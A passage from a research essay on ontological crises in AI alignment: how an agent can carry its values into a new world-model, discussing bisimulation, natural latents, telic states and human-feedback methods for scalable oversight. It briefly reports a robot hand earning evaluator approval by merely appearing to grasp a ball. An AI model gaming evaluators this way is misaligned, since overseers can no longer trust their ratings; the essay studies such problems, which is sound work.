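The AND/OR machine has a positive Φ and the COPY/OR machine has a Φ of zero. A correspondence based on dynamics matches their states exactly, one to one, and would give both states in a pair the same value. An agent that valued consciousness as IIT measures it would therefore lose the distinction between the machines in translation.

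Hanson and Walker count this against the theory. The machines differ mathematically only in which string of digits stands for which state, and Hanson and Walker ask what the first machine could be experiencing that the second is not. They propose that any measure of consciousness should give the same result for systems whose transitions match in this way. Not every machine has such a counterpart, because some computations need feedback unless the machine is made larger. For those computations, Hanson and Walker accept that feedback makes a functional difference.

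Doerig and colleagues had made a broader objection, the unfolding argument, based on the fact that a system without feedback can reproduce the input-output behaviour of one with feedback. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that if the supposed cause of consciousness need not go with any particular behaviour, no experiment on behaviour can directly test the theory's predictions.

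Supporters of IIT accept the consequence. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presents three systems that have the same input-output behaviour and overall dynamics but different internal causes and effects. It concludes that they don't have the same experience, because they differ in their intrinsic nature. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), critics have since challenged the premises of the unfolding argument on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds, and the debate continues.

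An engineer who opened the two machines could see how their parts are connected and calculate Φ. An agent that can inspect both could therefore have a goal about Φ, if its model describes the parts as well as the overall states. Someone who cares about experience itself would also need to know whether Φ measures it, and neither a behavioural test nor an inspection of the wiring can settle that.

### Is such a value worth keeping?

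One reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* replied that a person who thinks the universe ends where it can no longer affect them expects the same experiences as everyone else, so there is no point in arguing about it. The belief can still affect their choices. Someone has to decide whether to pay for the colony ship before it leaves. A person who thinks it will vanish on the way has no altruistic reason to pay, while a person who expects the colonists to live happily has one.

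Another reader described a sealed box that tortures someone for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. No one outside will ever observe the difference between this box and an empty one, yet the reader gave the torture a strongly negative value, as most people would.

Kosoy's worry about learning applies here too. An agent that cares about something unobservable must rely on the beliefs it started with. If it gave the first of the two hypotheses a probability of 0.6, it would choose + forever and never discover a mistake. But some of these beliefs are less arbitrary than others. Beliefs about the colony rest on laws that people have tested elsewhere, and beliefs about the box rest on knowing who built it and how. Nothing comparable supports a belief about "good" and "bad" in Kosoy's example. The case for preserving a value is therefore much stronger for the colony and the box than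 for a bare label, but instrumental states discard all of these distinctions once the agent can no longer test them.

Kosoy has since developed a framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, that lets an agent care about things it never observes. She told Filan (2022) on the podcast AXRP that the agent's values depend on which computations the universe is running and what they output. A distant person's suffering could be one of those computations. The agent doesn't care what the computations run on, so it doesn't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. It would presumably agree with Hanson and Walker, since their two machines perform the same computation.

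The framework lets an agent prefer that more programs run but never that fewer do, a restriction Kosoy calls its weirdest and most controversial feature. The agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the universe might always contain it. Since the agent also plans for the worst case, if it wanted a program not to run, it would have to assume that the program was running whatever it did. So although the agent can value things it will never see, it can't want the sealed box to be empty.

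## Can any behavioural equivalence fix value-relevant distinctions without presupposing them?

An equivalence based on outside observations merges the sealed torture box with an empty one, but an equivalence that must preserve a record of the contents keeps them apart. Rewards, declared outputs, controllability and sensor readings have all served as labels so far, and each choice preserved some values and lost others. The remaining question is whether any choice of labels could preserve the right distinctions without someone first specifying them.

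### Three ways a value can relate to the labels

Once an agent has chosen its labels, refinement gives the coarsest closed partition that preserves them. Two states in the same block have the same labels now and, whatever the agent does, the same probabilities of all later labels. The partition preserves a value if all states within each block have the same worth.

There are three possibilities: that condition fails, it holds and the labels included the value from the start, or it holds and they didn't.

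| Labels and value | Example with two switches | What happens to the value |
|---|---|---|
| The labels include the value | the label is a reward for the second switch | It survives, but the agent needs it on the new model to write the labels |
| The labels omit the value, but states with the same labelled behaviour have the same worth | a light shows the second switch, and the agent wants that switch on | It survives because of a fact about what the agent values |
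| States with the same labelled behaviour differ in worth | a light shows the second switch, and the agent wants the first switch on | The equivalence discards it |

If a designer chooses an output function to mark whatever the agent should care about, the labels already include the value, even if they aren't called rewards. Labels avoid presupposing the value only if the agent could attach them to its new model before knowing what it values there. It could do this with sensor readings but not with a translated reward.

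If the labels omit the value, it survives only if it treats merged states alike, and neither the dynamics nor the labels can show that it does. With a light on the second switch, refinement merges 00 with 10 and 01 with 11. Each of the four states may or may not count as a success, so there are sixteen possible yes-or-no goals. Only four of them treat merged states alike: success when the light is on, when it is off, always, and never. The agent gets the same two blocks whichever of the sixteen goals it has, so it can't tell from the blocks whether its goal is one of the four.

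### Are there any other possibilities?

Within a single model there is no fourth case, because the three cases come from answering two yes-or-no questions. An agent could preserve every value by refusing to merge any states, but it would then be using the states' names as labels, and the old names mean nothing in a new model. If it replaced the equivalence with a distance, states at distance zero would still either have the same worth or not. For other pairs, it would have to assume that states a small distance apart differ little in worth, which is again a claim about the value.

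A gap does appear when the new model contains behaviour that the old one never produced. In de Blanc's corridors, the sensors identify only the two ends. The four old cells all have different labelled behaviour, so any reward on them is a function of that behaviour. But none of the five new cells behaves exactly like an old one, because the two corridors differ in length. The rule "same behaviour, same worth" therefore leaves the worth of every new cell undefined.

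The agent could relax the rule and compare only what happens within a few steps.

| Steps compared | New cells that match one old cell | New cells that match two | New cells that match none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 5 | | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | | | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

If the agent wants to be at the right end, it finds new cell 5 as the match whether it looks zero, one or two steps ahead. If it wants to be in old cell 3, it finds a unique match, new cell 4, only by looking exactly one step ahead.

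The agent could also describe its goal differently. "The sensor shows the right end" and "the left end is exactly three steps away" both pick out cell 4 in the old corridor. In the new corridor, the first description picks out cell 5 and the second cell 4. De Blanc considered both destinations, and the old reward fits both descriptions perfectly. So even if a value is a function of labelled behaviour in the old model, someone still has to say how that function extends to behaviour the agent had not thought possible.

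### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting the properties that two states share, with every property weighted equally, would avoid choosing labels but make every pair of states equally alike. Satosi Watanabe published this result, the ugly duckling theorem, in 1969.

A property here is any yes-or-no predicate, identified with the set of things it is true of. Four states have $2^4 = 16$ subsets and therefore sixteen predicates, one for each of the sixteen goals above. A predicate true of two given states can be true or false of each of the other two, so any two states share $2^2 = 4$ predicates. In general, any two of $n$ things share $2^{n-2}$ predicates (Imafuku, 2025, *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*).

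| Pair of states | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | the first switch is on; at least one switch is on; the state is not 01; the state is any of the four |
| 00 and 11 | the switches agree; the state is not 01; the state is not 10; the state is any of the four |

Another four predicates are false of both states in a pair, and the remaining eight are true of only one. If we treat the predicates as goals, any two states have the same worth under eight of them and different worth under the other eight. Until we favour some goals over others, we have no reason to treat any distinction between two states as more important than any other.

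We could count only basic predicates, such as whether each switch is on. Then 01 and 11 share one property, since the second switch is on in both, and 00 and 11 share none. But we can also identify every state by whether the first switch is on and whether the two switches agree. Then 00 and 11 share one property, and 01 and 11 share none. We can define the terms of each description using the other's, so logic alone gives no reason to call either one basic.

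In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats his theorem and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" as examples of the same dependence on language. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The two descriptions of the corridor goal likewise agree on every cell the agent knew about and disagree on the new ones.

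Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls it absurd to conclude that all pairs of things are equally alike. One of the ways he lists to avoid this conclusion is to adopt a sparse conception of properties, on which only some predicates correspond to genuine properties.

Imafuku instead keeps all the predicates but weights them. He treats a predicate as a computer program that generates the set of things it is true of, and gives shorter programs more weight. A parameter modelled on temperature controls how much length matters. At high temperatures all programs count almost equally, and the ugly duckling result holds again. At low temperatures only the shortest program matters, and two objects are alike if adding the second to a description of the first takes little extra code.

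Choosing the predicate with the shortest program breaks the tie, but which program is shortest depends on the programming language. With only four states, we could design a language to make any one of the sixteen predicates the shortest to write. Even if we agreed on a language, the agent would need a reason to think that what it cares about has a short description.

### Similar in what respect?

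Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, uses the same count to argue that similarity can't be measured by the number of shared properties. He adds that calling two things similar is informative only once we say in what respect, and then the word "similar" is superfluous, because "similar in being red" just means that both are red. Saying that something moves is also incomplete until we give a frame of reference, he says, but giving one completes the statement instead of making it superfluous.

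His example is luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

Psychologists have since developed exact measures of similarity. Amos Tversky's 1977 measure increases with the features two things share and decreases with the features only one of them has, with weights that can vary with the context. To use such a measure, someone still has to supply the features and weights.

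Bisimulation also needs someone to choose the respects, but it isn't superfluous once they are chosen, because refinement can find distinctions that nobody named. Suppose we label the umbrella agent's days only by whether it has the right equipment for the weather. Refinement separates rainy days from dry ones, because deciding to carry an umbrella tomorrow is likely to be right if it is raining today and wrong if it is dry. So if we label states by what matters for its own sake, refinement can use the dynamics to find what else matters as a means to it.

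Mahadevan (2026), in *Universal Decision Learners*, uses category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps, to prove a general version of this dependence on labels. The modeller chooses which tests count and what each test records about a state, then merges states whose records are identical. The result is the coarsest simplification that preserves the records. Adding tests, like adding rewards to a family, can make this simplification finer but never coarser.

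Mahadevan points out that this procedure recovers bisimulation only if the tests record both rewards and transitions, or something equally informative, such as the value of every relevant policy. Recording only optimal values isn't enough. In Ravindran's four-state example, it would merge s2 and s3, which have the same optimal value but aren't bisimilar. An agent in an ontological crisis has no rewards on its new model to record. It can use Mahadevan's theorem to work out what any given set of tests will preserve, but not to decide which tests to declare.

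### Distinctions the world might supply

Some distinctions may stand out to any agent that tries to predict the world, whereas these arguments treat all distinctions as equal until someone chooses among them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out what it could refer to before hearing it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise.

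Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another agent's model. Each model has its own latent variables, and both models predict two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These might be detailed measurements of two separate parts of a gas. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

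The first condition, mediation, is that once we know the latent, neither observable gives us any more information about the other. The second, redundancy, is that we can work out the latent from either observable alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any large enough part of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one part give us almost no information about a distant part.

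Suppose the old model has a natural latent $\Lambda$, and the new model makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explains them with a different latent $\Lambda'$. If $\Lambda'$ meets the mediation condition, then $\Lambda$ is a function of $\Lambda'$. Given any value of $\Lambda'$, the two observables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of $\Lambda'$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda$.

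This function maps the new model to the old one, as de Blanc's $\phi$ does, so the agent can use it to translate any goal that depends only on $\Lambda$. De Blanc's temperature goal may be one of these. If the classical and quantum models predict the same measurements for two parts of the region, then anything in the quantum model that explains how those measurements are related also determines the temperature. The agent can then keep its goal even if its new model has no atoms.

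Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. A new model could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. So if the old latent is a function of the new one in every such model, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem tolerates small errors in both conditions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two results nearly always agree. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first, out of a maximum of 1 bit. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

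### Which latent, and which observables?

Natural latents still fall under the three possibilities. Redundancy makes the latent a function of either observable, so a goal that depends only on the latent is a goal about labelled behaviour. The theorem adds a guarantee that covers every new model meeting its conditions, including models the agent hasn't yet thought of. This improves on the corridor, where a goal could fit the old model perfectly and still be ambiguous in the new one. But the guarantee applies only if the agent's goal depends on a natural latent, and a natural latent may not exist.

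For the two switches, let the observables be the state now and the state after action $a$. Every state can follow every other, so the only quantity we can read with certainty from each is a constant. A constant doesn't meet the mediation condition, because under action $a$ the present state helps predict the next one. This pair therefore has no exact natural latent.

Now suppose the first switch never changes, and the second is equally likely to be on or off after every step. The position of the first switch is a natural latent between the two states, because it can be read from either one and they share no other information. An agent that wants the first switch on can use this latent to translate its goal, but an agent that wants the second switch on cannot.

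Choosing different observables reverses this result. If the observables are two lights that both show the position of the second switch, then that position is the natural latent and the first switch is left out of it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. That division affects which latents count as natural, so it works like a choice of labels.

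They also assume that the two models make the same predictions about the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their error bounds cover failures of mediation and redundancy, but not differences in these predictions. The models may differ on everything else, so a new theory can correct the old one elsewhere without affecting the translation. But the theorem doesn't apply if the agent's goal concerns what its old model got wrong, as with the distance between the two ends of the corridor.

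Even where natural latents exist and the models agree, shared concepts don't imply shared values. Two people can mean the same thing by "tree" and disagree about whether to cut one down. Natural latents are good candidates for the things a goal might be about, but an agent still needs its old goal to determine which of them it cares about.

### Values already in the state space

All of this assumes that the old model was a neutral list of states to which someone then added values. The philosopher Aronowitz argues that for people, the states and the values are not so separate. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart, but when she plans a meal she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. The question affects what she eats, since asking "spicy or not?" could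 lead to a different dinner. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former way of life, and that this value survives in how she divides up her options.

Aronowitz contrasts people with robots designed for a maze of hedges. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, one that finds its way out can use a floor plan, and one that clears the paths needs to represent how heavy the obstacles are. Someone who saw only the three lists of states could guess which robot had which job. The designer derived each list from the robot's goal, so the lists reflect those goals but contain no further values.

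Other things also shape how people divide up the world. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction. French tends to use a new verb for such a change, while German often doesn't.

If Aronowitz is right, translating the reward function alone can lose some of an agent's values. Suppose Masha adopts a nutrient-based model of food and perfectly translates her explicit preferences about taste and health. Meat and dairy would no longer be separate categories, so she would still lose any value encoded in that division.

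It is harder to say whether this would be a loss or an overdue correction. The French speakers presumably don't care more than the German speakers about people changing direction, so a division can come from habit or language without expressing a value. Aronowitz thinks that a mismatch like Masha's leaves a person ambivalent, and that either side could reasonably give way. Deciding which side should give way still requires a judgement about which divisions matter, and that judgement can't be derived from the state space alone.

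### States defined by goals

*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) defines states in terms of an agent's goals. For example, we sort objects by whether we can eat them when we are hungry, and by whether they can warm us when we are cold. Formally, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. A "telic state" is a set of distributions that the agent likes equally well, so changing the goal can change which states exist.

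Amir and colleagues applied the idea to rats choosing between two wells that delivered sugar water in different amounts or after different delays. For each rat, they estimated how much weight it gave to larger amounts, shorter delays and one side over the other. The estimated weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random. For one rat whose results they show in detail, reaction times correlated with the telic state but weren't consistently related to the number of trials it had completed.

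Telic states explicitly build value into the labels. The goal comes first and refers to observations and actions, which stay the same when the agent changes its model, so this isn't circular. But it makes the goal about the agent's experiences, the kind of goal de Blanc rejected. Amir and colleagues also note that telic states need not be Markovian, so knowing the current one may not be enough to predict the next. Grouping situations only by how much the agent likes them can merge some that lead to different futures, which the transition condition is meant to prevent.

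*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) lets goals and states change together. Its example is an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to finish in a region to its right. When the region moves further away, the agent can no longer reach it with the small policy changes it can make. The algorithm adds an intermediate state and revises the goal to rank this state above the starting point and below the target.

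The revision is useful to an agent with limited abilities, but it would be a risky way to preserve values through a change of model. The agent adds the intermediate state to its goal because it can reach that state, not because it already cared about it. If the agent later forgot why it had done so, it might settle for reaching that state.

### Vicious or merely unavoidable?

No behavioural equivalence can identify value-relevant distinctions from behaviour alone. Without labels, the dynamics allow all states to be merged, and any choice of labels already favours some values. But presupposing a distinction is viciously circular only if the agent needs the translated value to do so. This happens when the agent uses $R_{\text{new}}$ to find $\phi$ and $\phi$ to find $R_{\text{new}}$. An agent that bases the distinction on a light, a declared output or a pair of observables avoids this circle,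 although its choice may be a mistake.

The agent can catch some of these mistakes before it adopts a new model. It knows its old reward, so it can check that old states with the same labelled behaviour have the same reward. Suppose its old model already had two switches, with a reward for the first and a light on the second. Then 00 and 10 have the same labelled behaviour but different rewards, so the check fails and the agent knows that it needs another label. In the corridor, the check passes for every possible goal because all four old cells behave differently, but passing doesn't determine how to extend the goal to the fifth cell.

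Prediction also needs presuppositions. Goodman points out that the future is certain to resemble the past in some respect, since the next measurement will always lie on some curve through the earlier ones. We have to favour some curves over others to predict anything, and nobody takes this as a reason to give up on science. If we choose the wrong curve, we can discover the mistake from a later measurement. An agent that extends its goal wrongly to a new model can't discover its mistake from its sensors, because its predictions can all come true while it pursues the wrong thing.

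## What further information would fix the translation?

If the sensors can't reveal a wrong translation, the simplest remedy is to ask a person who knows what a few of the new states are worth.

### Labelling a few states

In the two-switch example, the dynamics left the agent with four candidate rewards: "first switch on", "first switch off", "second switch on" and "second switch off". Suppose someone tells the agent that state 10 is worth 1. Two candidates fit, "first switch on" and "second switch off". If the agent then learns that state 11 is also worth 1, only "first switch on" is left.

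Two labels identify one candidate only if their states differ in exactly one switch, which is true of four of the six pairs. Under all four candidates, 01 is worth 1 exactly when 10 is worth 0, so a label on 01 adds no information to a label on 10. The same is true of 00 and 11.

With labels of 0 or 1, $k$ labels can separate at most $2^k$ candidates, which grows quickly, so large models may need few labels. A hundred switches leave 200 candidates, because the reward could depend on any one switch and could be reversed. Eight labels are enough to separate them. We number the switches from 0 to 99 in binary and first label the state with every switch on, which shows whether the reward is reversed. We then label seven more states, one for each binary digit, in which the switches that are on are those with a 1 in that place. These seven labels, flipped if the reward is reversed, give the number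 of the right switch in binary.

Instead of giving rewards, the person could say which old state a new state matches. Gibbons and Laison (2009), in *Fixing Numbers of Graphs and Groups*, study the same problem for graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A graph's fixing number is the smallest number of points we must label, each differently, so that only the identity symmetry leaves them all in place. If the old and new models each have two switches, their four states form a square when we join those that differ in one switch. The square has the same eight symmetries as the model, so there are eight possible correspondences. The first state we match could have gone with any of four old states, so matching it leaves 8/4 = 2 correspondences. Matching one of its neighbours leaves only one, so the fixing number is 2.

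Each name that rules out any symmetries at least halves the number left, because the remaining ones form a subgroup, whose size divides the previous number. Gibbons and Laison conclude that the fixing number is at most the number of prime factors of the number of symmetries. For eight symmetries, that limit is three.

A reward label carries less information than a state's name, since several states can have the same reward. But the agent doesn't have to break a symmetry that leaves its reward unchanged. For example, if the old reward depended only on the first of two switches, reward labels on states 10 and 11 are still enough.

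With two labels, exactly one candidate fits whatever the answers are, so a mistaken label produces a wrong reward and the error goes undetected. Even labeling all four states would only show that one label is wrong, not which one.

A few labels help a lot only when the agent already has a short list of candidate maps. In de Blanc's five-cell corridor no exact map exists, so there is no such list, and a label on one cell gives no information about the other four unless the agent assumes something more about its reward. Someone also has to know the value of the labelled states, and a programmer who could judge quantum states directly would have had less need to define the goal in terms of atoms.

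### Pairing memories

The agent's own past may be able to supply labels. It can run both models over the same remembered history $h$ of actions and readings, which gives it a belief $b_{\text{old}}$ about the old states and a belief $b_{\text{new}}$ about the new ones. It can then require the expected rewards to agree:

$$\sum_s b_{\text{new}}(s \mid h)\, R_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o b_{\text{old}}(o \mid h)\, R_{\text{old}}(o).$$

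The agent knows everything here except $R_{\text{new}}$, so each history gives one linear equation for the new reward, and there is no circle.

Take a light that is right 90 per cent of the time and shows the old switch in the old model and the second switch in the new one. The agent starts with no idea how any switch is set. If it sees the light on, it believes with probability 0.9 that the old switch is on, and with probability 0.9 that the second new switch is on. It still knows nothing about the first. With the matching equation for an unlit light, this gives

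$$0.45\,[R(01)+R(11)] + 0.05\,[R(00)+R(10)] = 0.9,$$
$$0.05\,[R(01)+R(11)] + 0.45\,[R(00)+R(10)] = 0.1.$$

The solution is $R(01)+R(11)=2$ and $R(00)+R(10)=0$. If the new rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the old ones did, then 01 and 11 are each worth 1 and the other two states are worth 0. Without that limit, 01 could be worth 0 and 11 worth 2, because no history gives the agent evidence about the first switch. Without the light, every history leaves both beliefs even, and all four candidates satisfy the one equation that remains.

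The corridor is a harder test because the two models disagree about what can happen.

| What the agent remembers | Old model's cell | New model's cell |
|---|---|---|
| being at the left end | 1 | 1 |
| then one step right | 2 | 2 |
| then two steps right | 3 | 3 |
| then three steps right, seeing neither end | impossible | 4 |
| being at the right end | 4 | 5 |
| then one step left | 3 | 4 |
| then two steps left | 2 | 3 |
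| then three steps left, seeing neither end | impossible | 2 |

If the agent wanted to be at the right end, these memories consistently give new cell 5 a reward of 1 and the other new cells 0. If it wanted to be in old cell 3, they give new cell 3 a reward of 1 when the agent arrives from the left and 0 when it arrives from the right.

The memories that prove the corridor has a fifth cell are the ones that have no interpretation in the old model. If the old model allowed for slips, these memories would have an interpretation, perhaps that one of the steps had failed, but the translation would then depend on a false explanation.

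The method also assumes that the old beliefs were true. Under this equation, a traveller who wanted water and mistook mirages for it would now value mirages. The equation does not distinguish an old model that divided up the world differently from one that was wrong about where the agent was.

The agent's memories cover only situations it has already met. It could get more equations by feeding both models imaginary readings, but only readings that are possible under the old model. The new situations that a better theory predicts often have no such readings.

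### Acting on the average

An agent that can't get more information could average its candidate rewards. If all four are equally likely, every switch state averages 0.5 and the agent is indifferent. If it has ruled out the two reversed rewards, it is unsure only whether the reward depends on the first or the second switch. The averages are then 0 for 00, 0.5 for 01 and 10, and 1 for 11, so the agent prefers to have both switches on.

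With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent's best policy is to take action $a$ when both switches are on and $b$ otherwise. Each switch is then on in 8 of every 11 steps over the long run, so the agent earns about 0.73 per step whichever switch was the right one. If it had picked one of the two at random, it would have earned 0.83 or 0.5, an average of 0.67, so hedging gives both a higher average and a better worst case here.

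A single reward label has the same effect as ruling out the reversed rewards, because it leaves two candidates that share one best state. We can therefore say how much each label helps an agent that hedges.

| Reward labels | Candidates left | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.50 |
| one | 2 | 0.73 |
| two, on states that differ in one switch | 1 | 0.83 |

The indifference with four candidates comes from opposites cancelling. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the switches (1 if on, 0 if off), $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities of the two direct candidates, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ for those of their reverses. The average reward is

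$$q_1 + q_2 + (p_1 - q_1)\,x_1 + (p_2 - q_2)\,x_2.$$

A small imbalance restores the agent's preferences. If each direct candidate has probability 0.26 and each reverse 0.24, the average runs from 0.48 to 0.52, and the best policy is the same as if the agent had ruled out the reverses. It would work hard to get both switches on for an expected 0.51 per step instead of 0.50. The dynamics give no reason to favour either direction, so the imbalance would come entirely from the agent's initial beliefs.

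Averaging at least avoids the common difficulty of comparing rewards on different scales, because all four candidates get their values from the same old reward. Candidates from different translation methods might have no common scale.

An agent that hedges should also keep its list of candidates. If it stores only the average, its reward is 0.5 everywhere, so no label could improve its prospects and it has no reason to ask for one. An agent that keeps all four candidates can calculate that two labels would raise its expected reward from 0.50 to 0.83, so it would give up some reward to get them.

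### Extending the reward as simply as possible

De Blanc ends his paper with a variant of the problem in which there is one large model and the programmer gives utilities for only some of its states. He would like the agent to generalise to the rest, but leaves open how it would do so.

Kosoy's instrumental rewards are affine, so knowing a reward on the old model's states tells us its value on all mixtures of them. The new model may contain states outside that range. To extend the reward to these states, Kosoy suggests choosing the extension with the smallest slope, or choosing a projection that sends every instrumental state to the range the old model covers. But she expects that several choices will usually be equally good, because the natural measures of size for these spaces, unlike ordinary straight-line distance, don't come from an inner product.

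The boxes with two buttons show what goes wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the left button flashes green and $q$ the chance that the right one does, and suppose again that a box burns out after one press. The old model knew only boxes whose buttons match, and the agent valued two green buttons at 1 and two red ones at 0. The new model adds a box with a green left button and a red right one. Every affine extension has the form

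$$R(p,q) = \alpha p + (1-\alpha) q,$$

which makes the new box worth $\alpha$. With straight-line distance, the smallest slope is at $\alpha = 0.5$. In the natural distance for these states, two boxes are as far apart as the larger of their differences in $p$ and $q$, and the steepest change in reward per unit of distance is $|\alpha| + |1-\alpha|$. This equals 1 for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The new box could be worth anything in that range, and minimal slope gives no reason to prefer one value.

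Kosoy's other suggestion is to use Occam's razor. By her theorem, every instrumental reward has an experiment that can estimate it, so the agent could choose the extension whose experiment has the shortest program, or average over extensions with more weight on short programs. For the boxes, "press left and score 1 for green" is probably shorter than a rule that first tosses a coin to choose a button. This favours $\alpha = 1$ over $\alpha = 0.5$, but "press right" is about as short and gives $\alpha = 0$.

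Simplicity does better in the corridor. "The sensor shows the right end" is a shorter description of old cell 4 than "the left end is exactly three steps away", and it picks out the cell that de Blanc thought most plausible. With two switches, simplicity doesn't distinguish the first from the second, and whether "on" is simpler than "off" depends on the notation.

A related result suggests that simplicity often won't settle the sign of a goal. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski's sequel to Wentworth's essay, describes a theorem by Stuart Armstrong about inferring people's values from their behaviour. Many combinations of values and irrationality fit the same behaviour, and even among the simple ones it is easy to infer exactly the opposite of what the person wants.

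### Feedback from someone with other concepts

A person who can't read the agent's new model might still be able to judge what the agent does. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when such judgements determine a reward, given that people rate what they believe happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we know that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, we can treat the approval as approval of grasping.

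In their model, a person thinks in terms of features. The list $\lambda(\xi)$ gives the true strength of each feature in a course of events $\xi$, and $\varepsilon(o)$ gives the strengths the person believes in after observing $o$. The person's values are a list $R$ with one weight per feature. The true worth of $\xi$ and the person's rating of $o$ are then

$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R, \qquad F(o) = \varepsilon(o)\cdot R.$$

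Suppose we know $\lambda$, $\varepsilon$ and the ratings $F$, and want $G$. Lang and Forré give the example of Alice, a child who rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 give a weight of 2 for non-linear telling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness, so we can predict how much Alice would like any other story.

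The method works if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature lists that the person has at some point believed in. This condition is enough to make the model what Lang and Forré call complete, meaning that the ratings fully determine $G$. In their example of a failure, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them. None of the believed feature lists includes a security hole, so the ratings fit any weight on security holes, even one that rewards them. Adding a fifth piece of code in which the evaluator spots a hole fixes this, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

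So far the person and the AI use the same features. Now suppose the AI has its own features, with true strengths $\hat\lambda$ and its own account $\hat\varepsilon$ of what the person believes. A linear ontology translation is a linear map $\Psi$ from the AI's features to the person's such that $\Psi\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)$ for every $\xi$. It is belief-compatible if it also satisfies $\Psi\hat\varepsilon(o) = \varepsilon(o)$ for every observation $o$.

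If such a $\Psi$ exists and the AI's model is complete, then any weights on the AI's features that reproduce the person's ratings also give the true worth of everything that can happen. To see why, take the person's real weights $R$ and carry them back through $\Psi$ to get $\hat R = \Psi^{\mathsf T} R$. Then

$$\hat\lambda(\xi)\cdot \hat R = \Psi\hat\lambda(\xi)\cdot R = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R = G(\xi),$$

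and the same steps show that $\hat R$ reproduces the ratings. If other weights reproduce them too, the difference between the two sets of weights is invisible in the ratings, and completeness means that it has no effect on $G$ either.

This only requires that $\Psi$ exist, not that anyone know it, so the AI can learn the reward directly in its own terms without matching its features to the person's. None of the methods built on choosing a $\phi$ had this advantage.

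These conditions are hard to meet because the AI needs a good account of what the person believes, including their mistaken beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest taking $\hat\lambda$ from the internal activations of a large AI model, since researchers have found that such models represent many human concepts linearly. For $\hat\varepsilon$, they suggest prompting the same model to think like a human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments.

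They also show that knowing something about the person's values in advance can help. In one example, a hand can press a button in a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid from below, so they can't tell the upper row from the lower one. A reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would never affect the ratings. If we know that the person doesn't care how the scene is oriented, we can exclude rewards like this, and the ratings then determine the rest.

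The choice of features could reintroduce the circularity. Lang and Forré point out that we can always describe a person with a single feature called "goodness". This fits the ratings perfectly, but we would already have to know the values we were trying to infer to tell how much goodness each course of events contains. Their method helps only if the features and the person's beliefs are easier to find out than the values.

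An agent in an ontological crisis could treat its former self as the person giving feedback, using its old reward and beliefs to supply the ratings. Unlike the simple pairing of memories, this would allow for mistaken beliefs. If the traveller approved of a mirage because he believed it was water, that would count as approval of water, not of mirages. But the agent would have to describe its old beliefs in its new terms.

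### Choosing a method of translation

Each of these methods settles some questions about a person's values without the person's input. For example, in a world without ghosts, the true strength of "the ghosts are happy" is always zero, so in Lang and Forré's model it adds nothing to $G$, however much weight the person gives it.

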